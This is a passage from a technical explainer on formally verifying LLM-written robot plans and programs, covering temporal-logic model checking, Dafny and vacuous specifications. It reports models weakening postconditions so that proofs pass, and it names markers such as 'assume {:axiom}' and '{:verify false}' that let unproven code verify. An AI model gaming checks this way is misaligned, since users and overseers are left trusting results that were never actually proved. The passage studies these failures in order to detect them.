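ToolGate uses Hoare's notation but gives a weaker guarantee than a Hoare proof. A Hoare proof covers all runs in advance, whereas ToolGate checks the postcondition after each run, which is closer to testing. Liu and colleagues describe the precondition as the tool's weakest precondition, but calculating one in Dijkstra's sense requires the tool's code, which an agent normally cannot see for an online service.

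ToolGate checks a tool's result after the tool has run, which matters when the tool changes something. Suppose a booking tool charges the customer and then returns a badly formed confirmation number. ToolGate discards the number and keeps its state as it was before the call, so the state doesn't include the payment. An agent that relies on the state may book again. Discarding a bad result does no such harm when the tool only looks things up.

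Liu and colleagues compared ToolGate with five other ways of organizing tool use, on ToolBench, a collection with more than 16,000 programming interfaces, and MCP-Universe, which has tasks from real systems. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in ToolBench's three groups. The next best method, ToolChain*, completed 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5%. In MCP-Universe's repository-management tasks, their scores were 45.45% and 39.39%, which is probably a difference of two tasks, since all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/33. ToolGate had the highest completion rate with all four language models tested. When other models judged the quality of the solutions, however, ToolChain* beat it in ToolBench's third group with two of the four. These measures do not count the invalid or harmful calls that the contracts stopped.

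### Always and next

A precondition describes a single moment, but rules for robots and agents often concern the order of events, such as a rule that a robot must not drive off right after seeing a pedestrian. Such rules can be written in *linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977.

Its formulas describe a *trace*, which lists what is true at each successive moment of a run. If A is a statement about one moment, then

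- G A ("always") means that A is true now and at every later moment.
- X A ("next") means that A is true at the next moment.
- F A ("eventually") means that A is true now or at some later moment.

The rule about pedestrians becomes

G(pedestrian → X not publish velocity)

where the arrow means "implies" and "publish velocity" is the robotics term for sending a speed command to the wheels. In words, whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it does not send a speed command at the next moment. The rule allows both at the same moment, so a robot may already be sending a command when a pedestrian appears.

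This is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many moments. Once a speed command follows a pedestrian, the trace violates the rule whatever the robot does later. The part of the trace up to that point is called a *bad prefix*. In an example from RWTH Aachen lecture slides, a drinks machine must never release more drinks than the number of coins entered. "Pay, drink, drink" is a bad prefix for this rule. A goal such as "F everyone in the counseling room" has no bad prefixes, because everyone might still arrive later.

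### From a robot program to an automaton

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) check robot programs written by a language model against safety rules. The robot's designer supplies sensing functions, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, which return true or false, and action functions, such as `stop()` and `velocity_publisher()`, which make the robot act. Each function corresponds to a proposition that a rule can mention.

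The language model, GPT-4o-mini in the demonstrations, receives the functions and a task description and writes a program. An algorithm parses the program into a syntax tree, then translates each keyword and function call in the tree into a small piece of an *automaton*, a set of states with transitions between them. The algorithm uses a fixed list of translation rules and cannot handle constructs outside that list.

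For the task "turn right at a 90-degree intersection", the model wrote two programs, and one of them failed the pedestrian rule. A minimal program with the same fault is

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()     # make the turn
```

Its automaton has four states:

| State | Action in this state | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | halt if there is a pedestrian, otherwise move |
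| halt | stop | move |
| move | publish velocity | end |
| end | none | end |

The surroundings are a second automaton. With one sensing function it has two states, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and either can follow the other at any time. Combining the two automata gives eight states, each of which pairs a point in the program with something the sensor may report. The model checker NuSMV searches these states for a trace that breaks the rule. For the program above, it could return

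| Moment | Program state | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | pedestrian |
| 1 | halt | pedestrian, stop |
| 2 | move | publish velocity |

The faulty program makes the robot stop correctly for a pedestrian and then turn without looking again, even though that person is still there or another has arrived. Yang and colleagues ran the program on a real robot and photographed the robot moving with a pedestrian in view.

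Replacing `if` with `while` would fix the minimal program. The robot would then leave "halt" only if the sensor had just reported no pedestrian, so a speed command could never follow a sighting. Because the automaton is finite, the model checker covers runs of any length without an unwinding bound. In one of these runs, pedestrians keep arriving forever and the robot never turns. This run satisfies the rule because the rule does not require the robot to finish the turn.

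In another example, an indoor robot had to bring a backpack from the lounge. It was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. In one generated program, the robot asks someone to hand over the backpack and, if the answer is no, asks the next person. The model checker found that this program breaks the rule if the first person says no and takes the backpack away, because the robot then asks for a backpack that is no longer in the room. To find this error, a tester would have to think of a person who refuses and takes the backpack away.

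In the combined automaton, the surroundings can change arbitrarily, so the check does not miss a violation by overlooking a sequence of sensor readings. It can also raise false alarms, because some of these sequences could not really occur. For example, a stop sign may be there at one moment and gone the next, and the checker will reject a program that is unsafe only when this happens.

### A negation that reverses a rule

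Yang and colleagues used three rules to train the model on driving tasks. Two of them forbid a speed command right after the robot sees a pedestrian or a car. The other, as the 2024 version of the paper prints it, is

G(not (pedestrian or car or not stop sign) → X not stop)

The part before the arrow is true exactly when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car. Read literally, the rule therefore forbids the robot from stopping at a stop sign when the road is clear, although traffic law generally requires it to stop.

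The researchers probably meant that the robot should not stop without a reason, which would be the same formula with "stop sign" in place of "not stop sign". The extra negation changes two of the three cases:

| Situation | Rule as printed | Probable intention |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or car in view | may stop | may stop |
| Clear road with a stop sign | must not stop | may stop |
| Clear road without a stop sign | may stop | must not stop |

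The model checker would correctly confirm that a program satisfies the printed rule if it drives past every stop sign on a clear road, and violates the rule if it stops as the law requires.

The formula may be a misprint that never reached the researchers' software. The functions listed for this robot include a sensor for pedestrians but none for cars or stop signs, so the paper does not make clear how the check was set up. Either way, the mistake is easy to overlook because a formula with two nested negations looks much like the correct one.

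### Training the model on verified plans

A model checker can label programs as acceptable or not without human help, and Yang and colleagues used these labels to *fine-tune* the language model (train it further on selected examples). They had it write several programs for each driving task, kept those that satisfied all three rules, and trained it on 100 pairs of a task and an accepted program. Training took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

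Fine-tuning raised the probability that a program satisfied the rules by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent, on new driving tasks for the same robot. Including one worked example in the original model's prompt had about the same effect, so fine-tuning is most useful when no good example is available.

The gain was smaller on robots the model had not been trained for. Yang and colleagues tested the model on the indoor robot's backpack task and on a robot dog that had to find a target and send a signal. With 20 programs per task, the probability of satisfying each rule rose by 30 percent on average, which is the result given in the paper's abstract. If this means percentage points, it corresponds to six programs out of 20. One caption lists the backpack rule among those used in training, which contradicts the description of the indoor robot as new to the model.

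All these figures measure compliance with the rules. An empty program satisfies all three driving rules, just as it passes ESBMC's built-in checks, so selecting programs by these rules alone could teach a model to do less. There is no sign that this happened, and the researchers ran driving programs successfully on the robot, but no one could detect it from the reported probabilities. One remedy would be to add a rule that requires the program to complete the task, such as "F end of turn", along with an assumption that the road is eventually clear.

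### Do safe plans stay safe when run in sequence?

A long drive consists of short maneuvers such as going straight and turning left. If every maneuver is safe by itself, it would save much work to conclude that any sequence of them is safe too. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. In the 2024 version it has two conditions for running plan A and then plan B:

- Each plan satisfies the safety property by itself.
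- Take any finite trace that is not a bad prefix. Adding the label of the state where A ends and the label of the state where B starts does not make it one.

A *label* is the set of propositions that are true in a state. The theorem concludes that A followed by B satisfies the property.

This does not follow. The counterexample here is not from the paper. Let the rule be "signal at most once", which in temporal logic is

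G(signal → X G not signal)

It is a safety property, whose bad prefixes are the traces with two or more signals. Let A and B each do nothing, then signal, then do nothing:

```
A:            -  signal  -
B:            -  signal  -
A then B:     -  signal  -  -  signal  -
```

Each of the two plans signals once, so each satisfies the rule of at most one signal. The two labels where the plans join are empty, and a trace that satisfies the rule still satisfies it after two empty moments are added. Both conditions therefore hold, but the combined plan signals twice and breaks the rule.

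The published proof splits the combined trace into the part before the junction, the junction itself and the part after it, and argues that the whole trace has no bad prefix because no part contains one. But a violation can consist of one event in A and another in B, neither of which is a violation alone. The junction condition cannot detect this because it adds only two neighboring labels and leaves out everything B does later.

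The theorem's conclusion is still correct for the paper's seven rules. Each rule concerns either a single moment or two neighboring ones, so any violation in a combined run would have to occur within A, within B or across the junction. Neither A nor B contains a violation, because both plans passed their checks. None can occur at the junction either, because each plan's automaton begins in a state where the robot takes no action, and all seven rules only forbid actions. The driving sequences that Yang and colleagues built from verified maneuvers are therefore unaffected.

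Some rules that depend on the entire past also hold for two plans run in sequence if they hold for each plan alone. In the drinks machine, a safe plan never releases more drinks than it has received coins for, so it ends with a surplus of zero or more. The next plan is safe when it starts from a surplus of zero, so it is also safe when it starts from a larger one. The rule "signal at most once" does not carry over in this way, because if plans A and B each signal once, running both produces two signals.

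A sound method has to carry forward any information about earlier events that is needed to check the rule. Hoare's sequence rule does this with the condition R that links two pieces of code. Here B is safe only if R includes "no signal so far", and A cannot establish that. A tool could keep a small counter with the values "no signal yet" and "one signal", and check each plan once for each value the counter might have when the plan starts. For k plans this takes at most 2k checks, whereas there are k² ways to run two of them in succession and many more for longer sequences.

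In the abstract of the paper's November 2025 revision, Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that "any arbitrary combination of the verified programs" will satisfy the safety specifications. The two signaling plans are a counterexample to this claim too, unless the rules are restricted. The revised method also relies on the theorem in training. The model is trained to write only safe components, which takes half as long as training on complete programs, and the abstract again reports a 30 percent increase in compliant programs. This is a reasonable way to save time when the rules are about neighboring moments. For limits on a total, such as the number of payments or the amount of medicine dispensed, safe components would not be enough to make the whole program safe.

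### Plans in ordinary English

Yang and colleagues use fixed rules to translate a program into an automaton. If the plan is in English, a language model usually has to translate it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works on PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. Their simplified task was to decide whether a given plan is valid.

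The language model reads the description of the problem and the plan, sees one worked example, and writes input for NuSMV. The input is a *Kripke structure* (a set of labelled states and the permitted transitions between them) and a formula in temporal logic. Facts about objects become true-or-false variables, and the initial situation gives them their starting values. Each action becomes an update that takes effect only if its precondition holds. A variable named "stage" counts through the actions so that they occur in the right order. The formula is F(goal), so the plan counts as valid if it eventually reaches the goal.

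Ramani and colleagues also asked the same models to judge the plans directly, without any logic:

| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-5, model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgment | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% |
| GPT-5, direct judgment | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

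*Precision* is the share of accepted plans that were valid, and *recall* is the share of valid plans that the method accepted. "No verdict" mostly means that NuSMV could not read what the language model wrote. The other columns exclude these cases. Counting them as wrong lowers accuracy with model checking to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

Even when NuSMV could read GPT-4o's translations, the results were less accurate than answering "valid" every time would have been, since about 56% of the plans in these cases were valid (calculated from the table). GPT-5 did much better, and most of its errors were harmless rejections of valid plans. It rejected almost 7% of the valid plans but accepted less than 1% of the invalid ones.

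Direct judgment was more accurate for both models, and for GPT-5 it took about a third of the time. Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still valuable because a direct judgment comes with no guarantee. But as with TrustedCode, the guarantee covers only the language model's translation. The researchers report that some of GPT-5's translations passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Still, a person or another program can inspect the translation, which is harder to do with a verdict alone.

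The formula can be true even when the plan is invalid. If an action's precondition is false, the update has no effect and the plan moves on to the next stage, so an impossible but unnecessary action does not stop the plan from reaching its goal. In the counseling example, one could add "escort P4 back" as a second step, when P4 is still in the waiting room. The step is impossible, so the plan is invalid, but F(goal) would still be true. GPT-5's high precision suggests that such plans were rare in the test or that its translations included a further check.

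A model checker also adds little on these problems. A fixed list of actions with a known starting point has only one possible run, which a simple program can replay, as in the table for the counselor. Model checking is worthwhile when the plan has branches or the surroundings can change, as with the pedestrian.

### Asking the user to confirm the rules

In VeriPlan, the system that supplied the counseling example, the language model GPT-4 writes a plan from the user's request. A *rule translator* turns the user's conditions into temporal logic and then back into English so that the user can confirm or correct them. The user also sets how strictly each rule applies, using sliders. A model checker then compares the plan with the rules and reports violations to the user and GPT-4, which revises the plan.

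The counseling example shows why confirmation helps. "P2 and P3 cannot be left alone together" might mean that the counselor must be with them whenever they share a room, or only that someone else must be with them. Under the second reading, P4 could act as a chaperone, and the counselor could leave all three relatives in the waiting room. The checker has to use one reading, and the user knows which is right. Reading the rule back in English helps only if the wording shows the difference, because a user who sees their own sentence repeated will agree with it whichever formula the checker uses.

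Lee and colleagues evaluated VeriPlan with 12 people, who tried it with different features removed. The participants rated the quality of the plans, their control over the system and its transparency more highly with model checking. Plans could be more flexible when participants could set how strict the rules were. The ratings are evidence of how people experience such a system, but they do not establish that the plans were better. Twelve participants are also too few to estimate how often users would notice a wrong rule.

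### Larger plans and checks during the run

The number of states limits how far these methods scale. With n sensing functions that return true or false, the environment has 2^n possible states. The transition system of Yang and colleagues allows a transition from each state to every state, including itself, which gives 4^n transitions. Three sensing functions, for pedestrians, cars and stop signs, give 8 states and 64 transitions, while 20 give about a million states and a trillion transitions. NuSMV's symbolic methods help, but they do not remove the state explosion described in the third section. Distances, speeds and times make it worse because each takes many bits to represent. The published robot rules avoid these quantities by using propositions such as "pedestrian", so how close a pedestrian must be for the proposition to be true depends on the sensing function.

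One alternative is to check each command just before the robot carries it out. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) builds real-time guardrails for a four-legged robot controlled by a language model. It uses *reactive synthesis*, which automatically constructs a program that follows given rules however its surroundings behave. The rules can refer to numbers stored as bit-vectors as well as to true-or-false facts. The guardrail works however the language model arrived at a command, so nobody has to translate the whole plan. But it detects a problem only during the run, when the robot may already be halfway through a task it cannot finish safely.

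Checking a plan before execution leaves time to write a better one. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* criticizes verifiers that only reject unsafe plans and proposes one that also gives the planner the cause of the failure. This applies ESBMC-AI's repair loop to robot plans, and here too a repair may drop part of the task.

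## Why can a program that satisfies its specification still do the wrong task?

Verification checks a program against a specification. It does not check whether the specification matches the user's task, so the verifier reports the same success either way. That result can mislead if the file assumes something instead of proving it, if the specification allows wrong results, or if the specification precisely describes a different task. The division program from the second section can illustrate each failure.

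### An assumption in place of a proof

The following Dafny method has the full specification of division, with "requires" for the precondition and "ensures" for the postcondition:

```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0
  ensures x == y*q + r && 0 <= r < y
{
  q := 0; r := x;
  assume {:axiom} r < y;
}
```

The program divides 13 by 3 and returns quotient 0 and remainder 13. Dafny accepts it because the last line makes the verifier assume r < y without proof, and the rest of the postcondition follows from the two assignments and the precondition. Another marker, `{:verify false}`, turns off the check for a whole method. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes both as known ways to bypass a proof.

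A text search finds these markers. Dafny's `expect` statement is easier to overlook because it looks like a test. At run time, `expect q == 4` stops the program if q is not 4, but during verification Dafny assumes that the condition is true. A file of such statements can therefore pass the verifier even if every one of them would fail at run time.

### A specification that allows wrong results

Now suppose the file contains no assumptions, but the postcondition is only x = y·q + r, without the limits on r. The program

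```
q := 0; r := x
```

satisfies it. Working backwards, the assignment rule for r := x gives x = y·q + x, and the rule for q := 0 gives x = y·0 + x, which is true for every x and y. The proof is valid, and the program again returns 0 and 13 for 13 divided by 3. The correct program with the loop satisfies the same postcondition, so verifying that one would not have revealed the gap.

A contradictory precondition is worse. To reject a program S, the solver needs a state in which the precondition P is true and wp(S, Q), the weakest precondition for the postcondition Q, is false. If P says that y > 0 and y < 0, no state makes P true, so there is no counterexample for any program or postcondition. Even this triple is valid:

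{y > 0 and y < 0} q := 7 {0 = 1}

The check is vacuous, like that of the harness with contradictory assumptions in the third section.

Some preconditions exclude only a few valid inputs. In one task from the *Verina* benchmark (2025), a number k can be as large as the number of distinct entries in a list, but OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a precondition that requires k to be smaller. A proof based on this precondition would not cover the case where the two are equal, although users may well call the program with such inputs.

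### A precise specification of another task

The full specification of division allows exactly one answer for each pair of inputs. For 13 and 3, the answer is quotient 4, remainder 1. Suppose the user asked how many boxes are needed for 13 items if each box holds 3. The correct answer is 5, since the last item needs a box too. A model that treats the request as ordinary division can write a complete specification, a correct program and a valid proof, but the program will give a quotient of 4, which is one box too few.

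The stop-sign rule in the previous section may have been an error of this type. In code from language models, such errors often come from requests that leave something open. Yuan and colleagues found that underspecified requests caused 43.6% to 46.7% of the bugs that a person could recognize from an English description of the code. In these cases, the model made a plausible choice that the user never confirmed.

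### An audit of programs that Dafny had accepted

Vempaty and colleagues measured failures that a "verified" label can hide. They checked whether Dafny accepts the file, whether the proof is tied to a separate specification, and whether that specification captures the request. An output can fail at any of these three points, which they call the *failure surfaces* of verified code generation.

To test for a tie to the specification, a program reads the Dafny file without running it. To pass, the method must have at least one postcondition that refers to a predicate or function defined in the specification file. The test takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

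They applied it to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In this pipeline, a language model writes a Dafny program, which the Dafny compiler translates into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three collections of short programming tasks. The last two rows of the table give percentages of the accepted programs.

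| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| With a postcondition tied to the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition for Dafny to prove, so it checked that they terminate and never read outside an array, but nothing about their answers. On HumanEval, 106 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed the standard tests, and at least 355, or 22%, failed a larger set of tests (calculated from the published counts).

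There is no sign that the model was trying to cheat. The example in Li's prompt has no postcondition and lists the expected results as `expect` statements, and the model's programs mostly have the same form. Vempaty and colleagues note that they did not try other prompts, so they cannot be certain that the prompt is the cause. They blame the practice of summarizing such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, not the pipeline itself.

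The 1.9% is not the share of programs with a meaningful specification. The `Divide` method above has a complete postcondition but would fail the test, because the postcondition doesn't name a predicate from another file. Conversely, a postcondition that names such a predicate passes even if the predicate is always true. In one of the paper's examples, a method should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result not be negative. The method returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the file passes both Dafny and the test. The figure in the row for any postcondition is safer to quote, because without a postcondition the proof establishes nothing about the result.

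The paper's other system, VCG, uses separate agents to write the specification, the code and the proof. It rejects every component whose postconditions are not tied to the specification. Vempaty and colleagues developed VCG, and Emergence AI's *VCG* page advertises its "integrity checks that reject vacuous verifications". They therefore stand to benefit from a measure on which their system scores 100%, but they also report where it fails.

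VCG produced fully verified Rust programs in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one benchmark, and 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another benchmark, it produced them in 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, and 229 (14.8%) failed. These failures may come from weak or wrong specifications, or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the programs to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The paper does not separate these causes.

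*Post2Exe*, a check from the second benchmark, VeriContest, tests specifications more directly. It turns a postcondition into a runnable function and tests whether that function accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535, or 40.7%, also passed Post2Exe and VeriContest's other checks, one of which compares the precondition with a reference. Since the code and proofs of these programs had already passed, most of the failures probably lie in the preconditions and postconditions. A program can therefore pass the hidden tests while its proof establishes much less than the task requires.

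### The same errors in specifications written by people

Kolyakov and colleagues, whose study of bounded model checking in open-source projects appeared in the third section, also looked for mistakes in the properties. They examined 2,005 harnesses from 24 projects that use CBMC or Kani. In 35 harnesses from ten projects, the check did not express what its author had apparently meant, and 34 of the 35 still verified successfully. (Another passage in the paper counts 21 harnesses in four projects, but the individual error types add up to 35.)

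One example comes from s2n-tls, an encryption library. The harness should confirm that a function has correctly combined a high byte and a low byte into one number:

`assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);`

In C, `==` takes precedence over `|`, so the assertion compares the result with only the low byte, then combines the outcome with the shifted high byte. Suppose hi is 1 and lo is 2. The function should store 258 but stores 7. Comparing 2 with 7 gives 0, and combining this with 256 gives 256. C treats any nonzero number as true, so the assertion holds. It can detect a wrong result only when the high byte is 0.

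Another example is a real case of contradictory assumptions. A harness in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level processor functions, contains

```
let p = addr != A || addr != B;    // A and B are different
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both A and B, so p is always true. When `panic_mode` is false, the assumption therefore fails for every address, and Kani discards every run. The harness was supposed to check the ordinary cases, in which the code should not panic, but it checked none of them.

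The most common errors were faulty assumptions like this one and faulty copies of old values, each found in eight harnesses. In mlkem-native, a cryptographic library, a contract is supposed to check that an array keeps its old contents under certain conditions, but it saves the array's address instead of its contents. After the function runs, that address points to the new contents, so the check compares each entry with itself. A function that overwrote the whole array would pass this part of the contract. Three other harnesses used `=`, which assigns a value in C, where they needed `==`, which compares two values.

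Kolyakov and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit histories for only 5.2% of the harnesses, although some AI use may not have been recorded. People probably wrote most of the rest, so these mistakes are not unique to language models.

The 35 harnesses are 1.7% of the total, but the real share is probably higher. The language model GPT-6.1-sol searched for suspicious properties and one of the researchers reviewed its findings, so the count leaves out anything the model missed, as well as properties that are correct but too weak. The figure therefore can't show whether people or models write better specifications.

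### How well do models turn descriptions into specifications?

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), models turned the comments in a program into postconditions that a computer can check as the program runs. Some of these postconditions distinguished the faulty version of a program from the corrected one for 64 real bugs from large Java projects. This shows that models can write useful postconditions, but a postcondition that detects one bug can still be far from complete.

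Industrial requirements are harder. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, built SpecVerify, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate requirements for nine Lockheed Martin aerospace systems into assertions for ESBMC. Its verification accuracy was 46.5%, about the same as NASA's CoCoSim tool, with fewer false positives. This figure does not measure translation alone. The language models sometimes misread a requirement, but the difficulty was also partly in the calculations, since established tools had left 29 of the requirements undecided. The language models in this study are also long outdated.

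The August 2026 study by Yang and colleagues tested specifications on correct and incorrect outputs. The low scores were partly due to the difficulty of the proofs, as explained two sections ago, but many specifications failed earlier because they did not compile. DeepSeek-V3.1's specifications compiled in 7.93% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's in 78.05%. Among the three strongest models, 45% of the compilation errors came from mixing up types, such as two kinds of integer. Compilation errors do little harm, because a specification that does not compile can't give anyone false confidence.

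None of the specifications that accepted all the correct outputs was found to accept an incorrect one. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the tasks, which leave little room for a specification that is nearly right. Their check is also lenient, because a specification fails only if the language model finds a proof that the specification accepts a wrong output. Along with each description, the models saw a correct reference program, which users normally don't have.

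*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the more realistic case in which the program may be wrong. It used 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 were incorrect. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received the problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for Frama-C, a deductive verifier for C.

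If a program is wrong, verifying it against a specification that matches the description should fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that verification sometimes succeeded anyway, because the specification was either too weak to exclude the error or *misled* by the program. For the faulty division program from the third section, which stops counting at 3, a model might write a weak specification that requires only that q is not negative, or a misled one that requires q to be the smaller of 3 and the true quotient, which is exactly what the faulty program computes. To tell the two apart, the researchers ran each program on up to 40 test cases and checked the specification on every run. A weak specification accepts many of the wrong results, whereas a misled one may also reject correct results.

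The researchers then used verification results to predict whether a program was correct. This worked less well than HoarePrompt, in which a language model describes the program's states in ordinary English and then gives a verdict. The comparison is somewhat unfair to verification, because a correct program counted as incorrect whenever Frama-C could not complete the proof. Still, the result is similar to the one for plans in the previous section, where a direct judgment was also more accurate than a model's translation into logic.

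### Why errors in the code and specification can coincide

A specification helps catch mistakes in code because a mistake will usually contradict it. A contradiction is less likely if the same model writes both the code and the specification. A model that misreads the request for boxes as a request for ordinary division will make the same mistake in both, so the code will satisfy the specification.

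The program and specification may also agree because the model wrote the specification after seeing the program and described what the program does instead of what the user asked for. If the proof fails, the model can change either the program or the specification. Removing a condition from the postcondition is often easier than correcting the program or finding a proof, and TrustedCode's model sometimes removed conditions.

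Having different models write the code and the specification could reduce the number of programs that are verified but wrong. Suppose a request has two readings, and a model chooses the wrong one with probability 0.2. If one model writes both the code and the specification from the same reading, 20% of its results are verified but wrong. If two models choose their readings independently, one for the code and one for the specification, both are wrong in 0.2 · 0.2 = 4% of cases. They disagree in 2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 32% of cases, in which the proof should fail and someone can ask the user what they meant.

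Real errors are more concentrated, because some requests are much more ambiguous than others. Suppose half of all requests are clear, and each model misreads the other half with probability 0.4. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but both are wrong 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 8% of the time, twice as often as before. If all models misread the same fifth of requests, separate authors make no difference.

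The data from Yang and colleagues suggest that different models have trouble with the same problems. Out of 164 problems, GPT-5 wrote passing specifications for 25 and Claude 4.5 Opus for 24. If their successes were independent, we would expect them to share about 4 (25 · 24 / 164), but they shared 8. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with 46, shared 18 with GPT-5, where independence would give 7. Part of the overlap probably arises because all the specifications had to go through the same prover, which handles some problems more easily than others. The numbers also measure shared successes rather than identical mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about misreadings.

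### How can one check a specification?

Several checks can expose a bad specification without a reference to compare it with. The table shows the results of four of them on the faulty division specifications from the start of this section.

| Check | Contradictory precondition | Postcondition without limits on r | Full division, but the user wanted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try it on known inputs and outputs | Detects it, since the precondition excludes 13 and 3 | Detects it if the examples include a wrong answer such as 0 and 13 | Detects it if the user supplies the answer 5 |
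| Put errors into the code and verify again | Detects it, since every faulty version passes | Detects it with some errors | Misses it |
| Search for a run that meets all the assumptions | Detects it, since there is none | Misses it | Misses it |
| See which code the proof relied on | Detects it, since the proof needs no code | Detects it for the program with the loop, misses it for the two assignments | Misses it |

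**Known inputs and outputs.** Examples are the only entry in the table that can expose a specification of the wrong task, because they add information about what the user wants. They need to include wrong outputs as well as correct ones, since a specification that accepts everything would accept all the correct ones. To get wrong outputs, Yang and colleagues altered programs by swapping operators, changing constants and having a language model insert subtle mistakes, then kept every output that differed from the correct one.

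Post2Exe runs the postcondition on the examples, while the method of Yang and colleagues requires a proof for each example. Running the postcondition is faster and doesn't depend on a prover, but some specifications can't be run, such as a claim about all integers. The examples also have to come from someone who knows the answer. If the model that misread the request also writes the examples, it will give 4 as the number of boxes.

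*Mutation testing* checks a specification by introducing errors into correct code and seeing whether the specification rejects the result. For example, if the loop test in the correct division program is changed from y ≤ r to y < r, the program divides 12 by 3 with quotient 3 and remainder 3. The equation x = y·q + r still holds, so the weak postcondition accepts the changed program. The full postcondition rejects it because the remainder is not smaller than 3.

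When a specification is tested by introducing errors into the code, the choice of errors matters. In the s2n-tls example, a function that adds 1 to every result would violate the assertion when the high byte is 0, but one that ignores the high byte would pass. With a deductive verifier, a rejected change can also be misleading, because the change may violate a loop invariant even though the postcondition is too weak to exclude it. A bounded model checker that unrolls the loops avoids this problem. Kolyakov and colleagues recommend mutation testing and checking whether a property would have detected the project's past bugs.

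**Vacuity.** Adding the assertion "false" after a set of assumptions tests whether they contradict each other. If the verifier accepts the assertion, no run reaches it. This test would have exposed the harness in x86_64. In a related problem, runs start normally but end too early. Kolyakov and colleagues measured which lines of code each check covered and found eight harnesses in which execution stopped before the intended assertions.

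Tomb and Joshi, researchers at Amazon, adapted the idea of coverage from model checking to deductive verification. A part of the program is uncovered if the proof would still succeed with anything in its place. When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that contradict each other. Code that contributes nothing to the core was not used in the proof. Tomb and Joshi report that the overhead is reasonable and that the method can detect both vacuous proofs and code that the specification leaves unconstrained.

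If termination need not be proved, x = y·q + r is a sufficient invariant for the weak postcondition of division. Each pass through the loop preserves it whether or not y ≤ r, and it is identical to the postcondition, so the proof never uses the loop's test. The tool would report the test as uncovered, which points to the missing condition r < y. But if a model had written only the two assignments before the loop, the program would pass without a warning, because the tool finds only code that is irrelevant to the specification, and the proof uses both assignments.

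The calculation above shows that having separate authors for the specification and the code helps only if they sometimes read a request differently. Clover's agreement checks rely on such differences when they have a model reconstruct each version of a function from another. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a weaker form of separation. Their workflow, RULER, first has the model state the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone. The model then receives the code, and a second model judges whether the specification still matches the description. RULER can stop even when verification fails, which removes the pressure to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Neither RULER nor the other workflow they tried fully prevented weak and misled specifications.

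Only the user can settle what an ambiguous request meant, but most users cannot read formal logic. Yuan and colleagues therefore translate the code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description can't omit details as a free-form summary can. A language model compares the description with the request and highlights passages that may not match, and the user answers a specific question about each. In the team's bug study, 82% to 83% of the bugs were recognizable in the English description, usually from one line and its neighbors. Most of the other bugs involved Python itself, such as using the wrong library function.

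In the evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, 28.7% to 73.2% of programs passed their tests before review and repair, and 65.4% to 93.5% passed afterward, depending on the benchmark and model. The improvement comes from the whole system, which also includes automatic checks of library calls and a bounded model checker. Users reviewed a description of the code, so the study does not show how well people would review a translated specification. Such a translation could help with mistakes like the one in s2n-tls, because a reader would see in English that the assertion compares only the low byte with the result. The original line looks right at a glance and had remained in a widely used encryption library.

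## What does a proof leave unchecked?

A program can fail even if its specification matches exactly what the user wants and a verifier has accepted the proof. The proof is about a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The *trusted computing base* is everything the proof relies on but does not check. It usually includes the verifier, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the processor. Researchers who have searched verified software for errors have found most of them in this base or in unverified code next to it, and hardly any in the part the proof covered.

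### From source code to a running machine

Most deductive verifiers reason about source code, but the computer runs what the compiler makes of it. This C function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255:

```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

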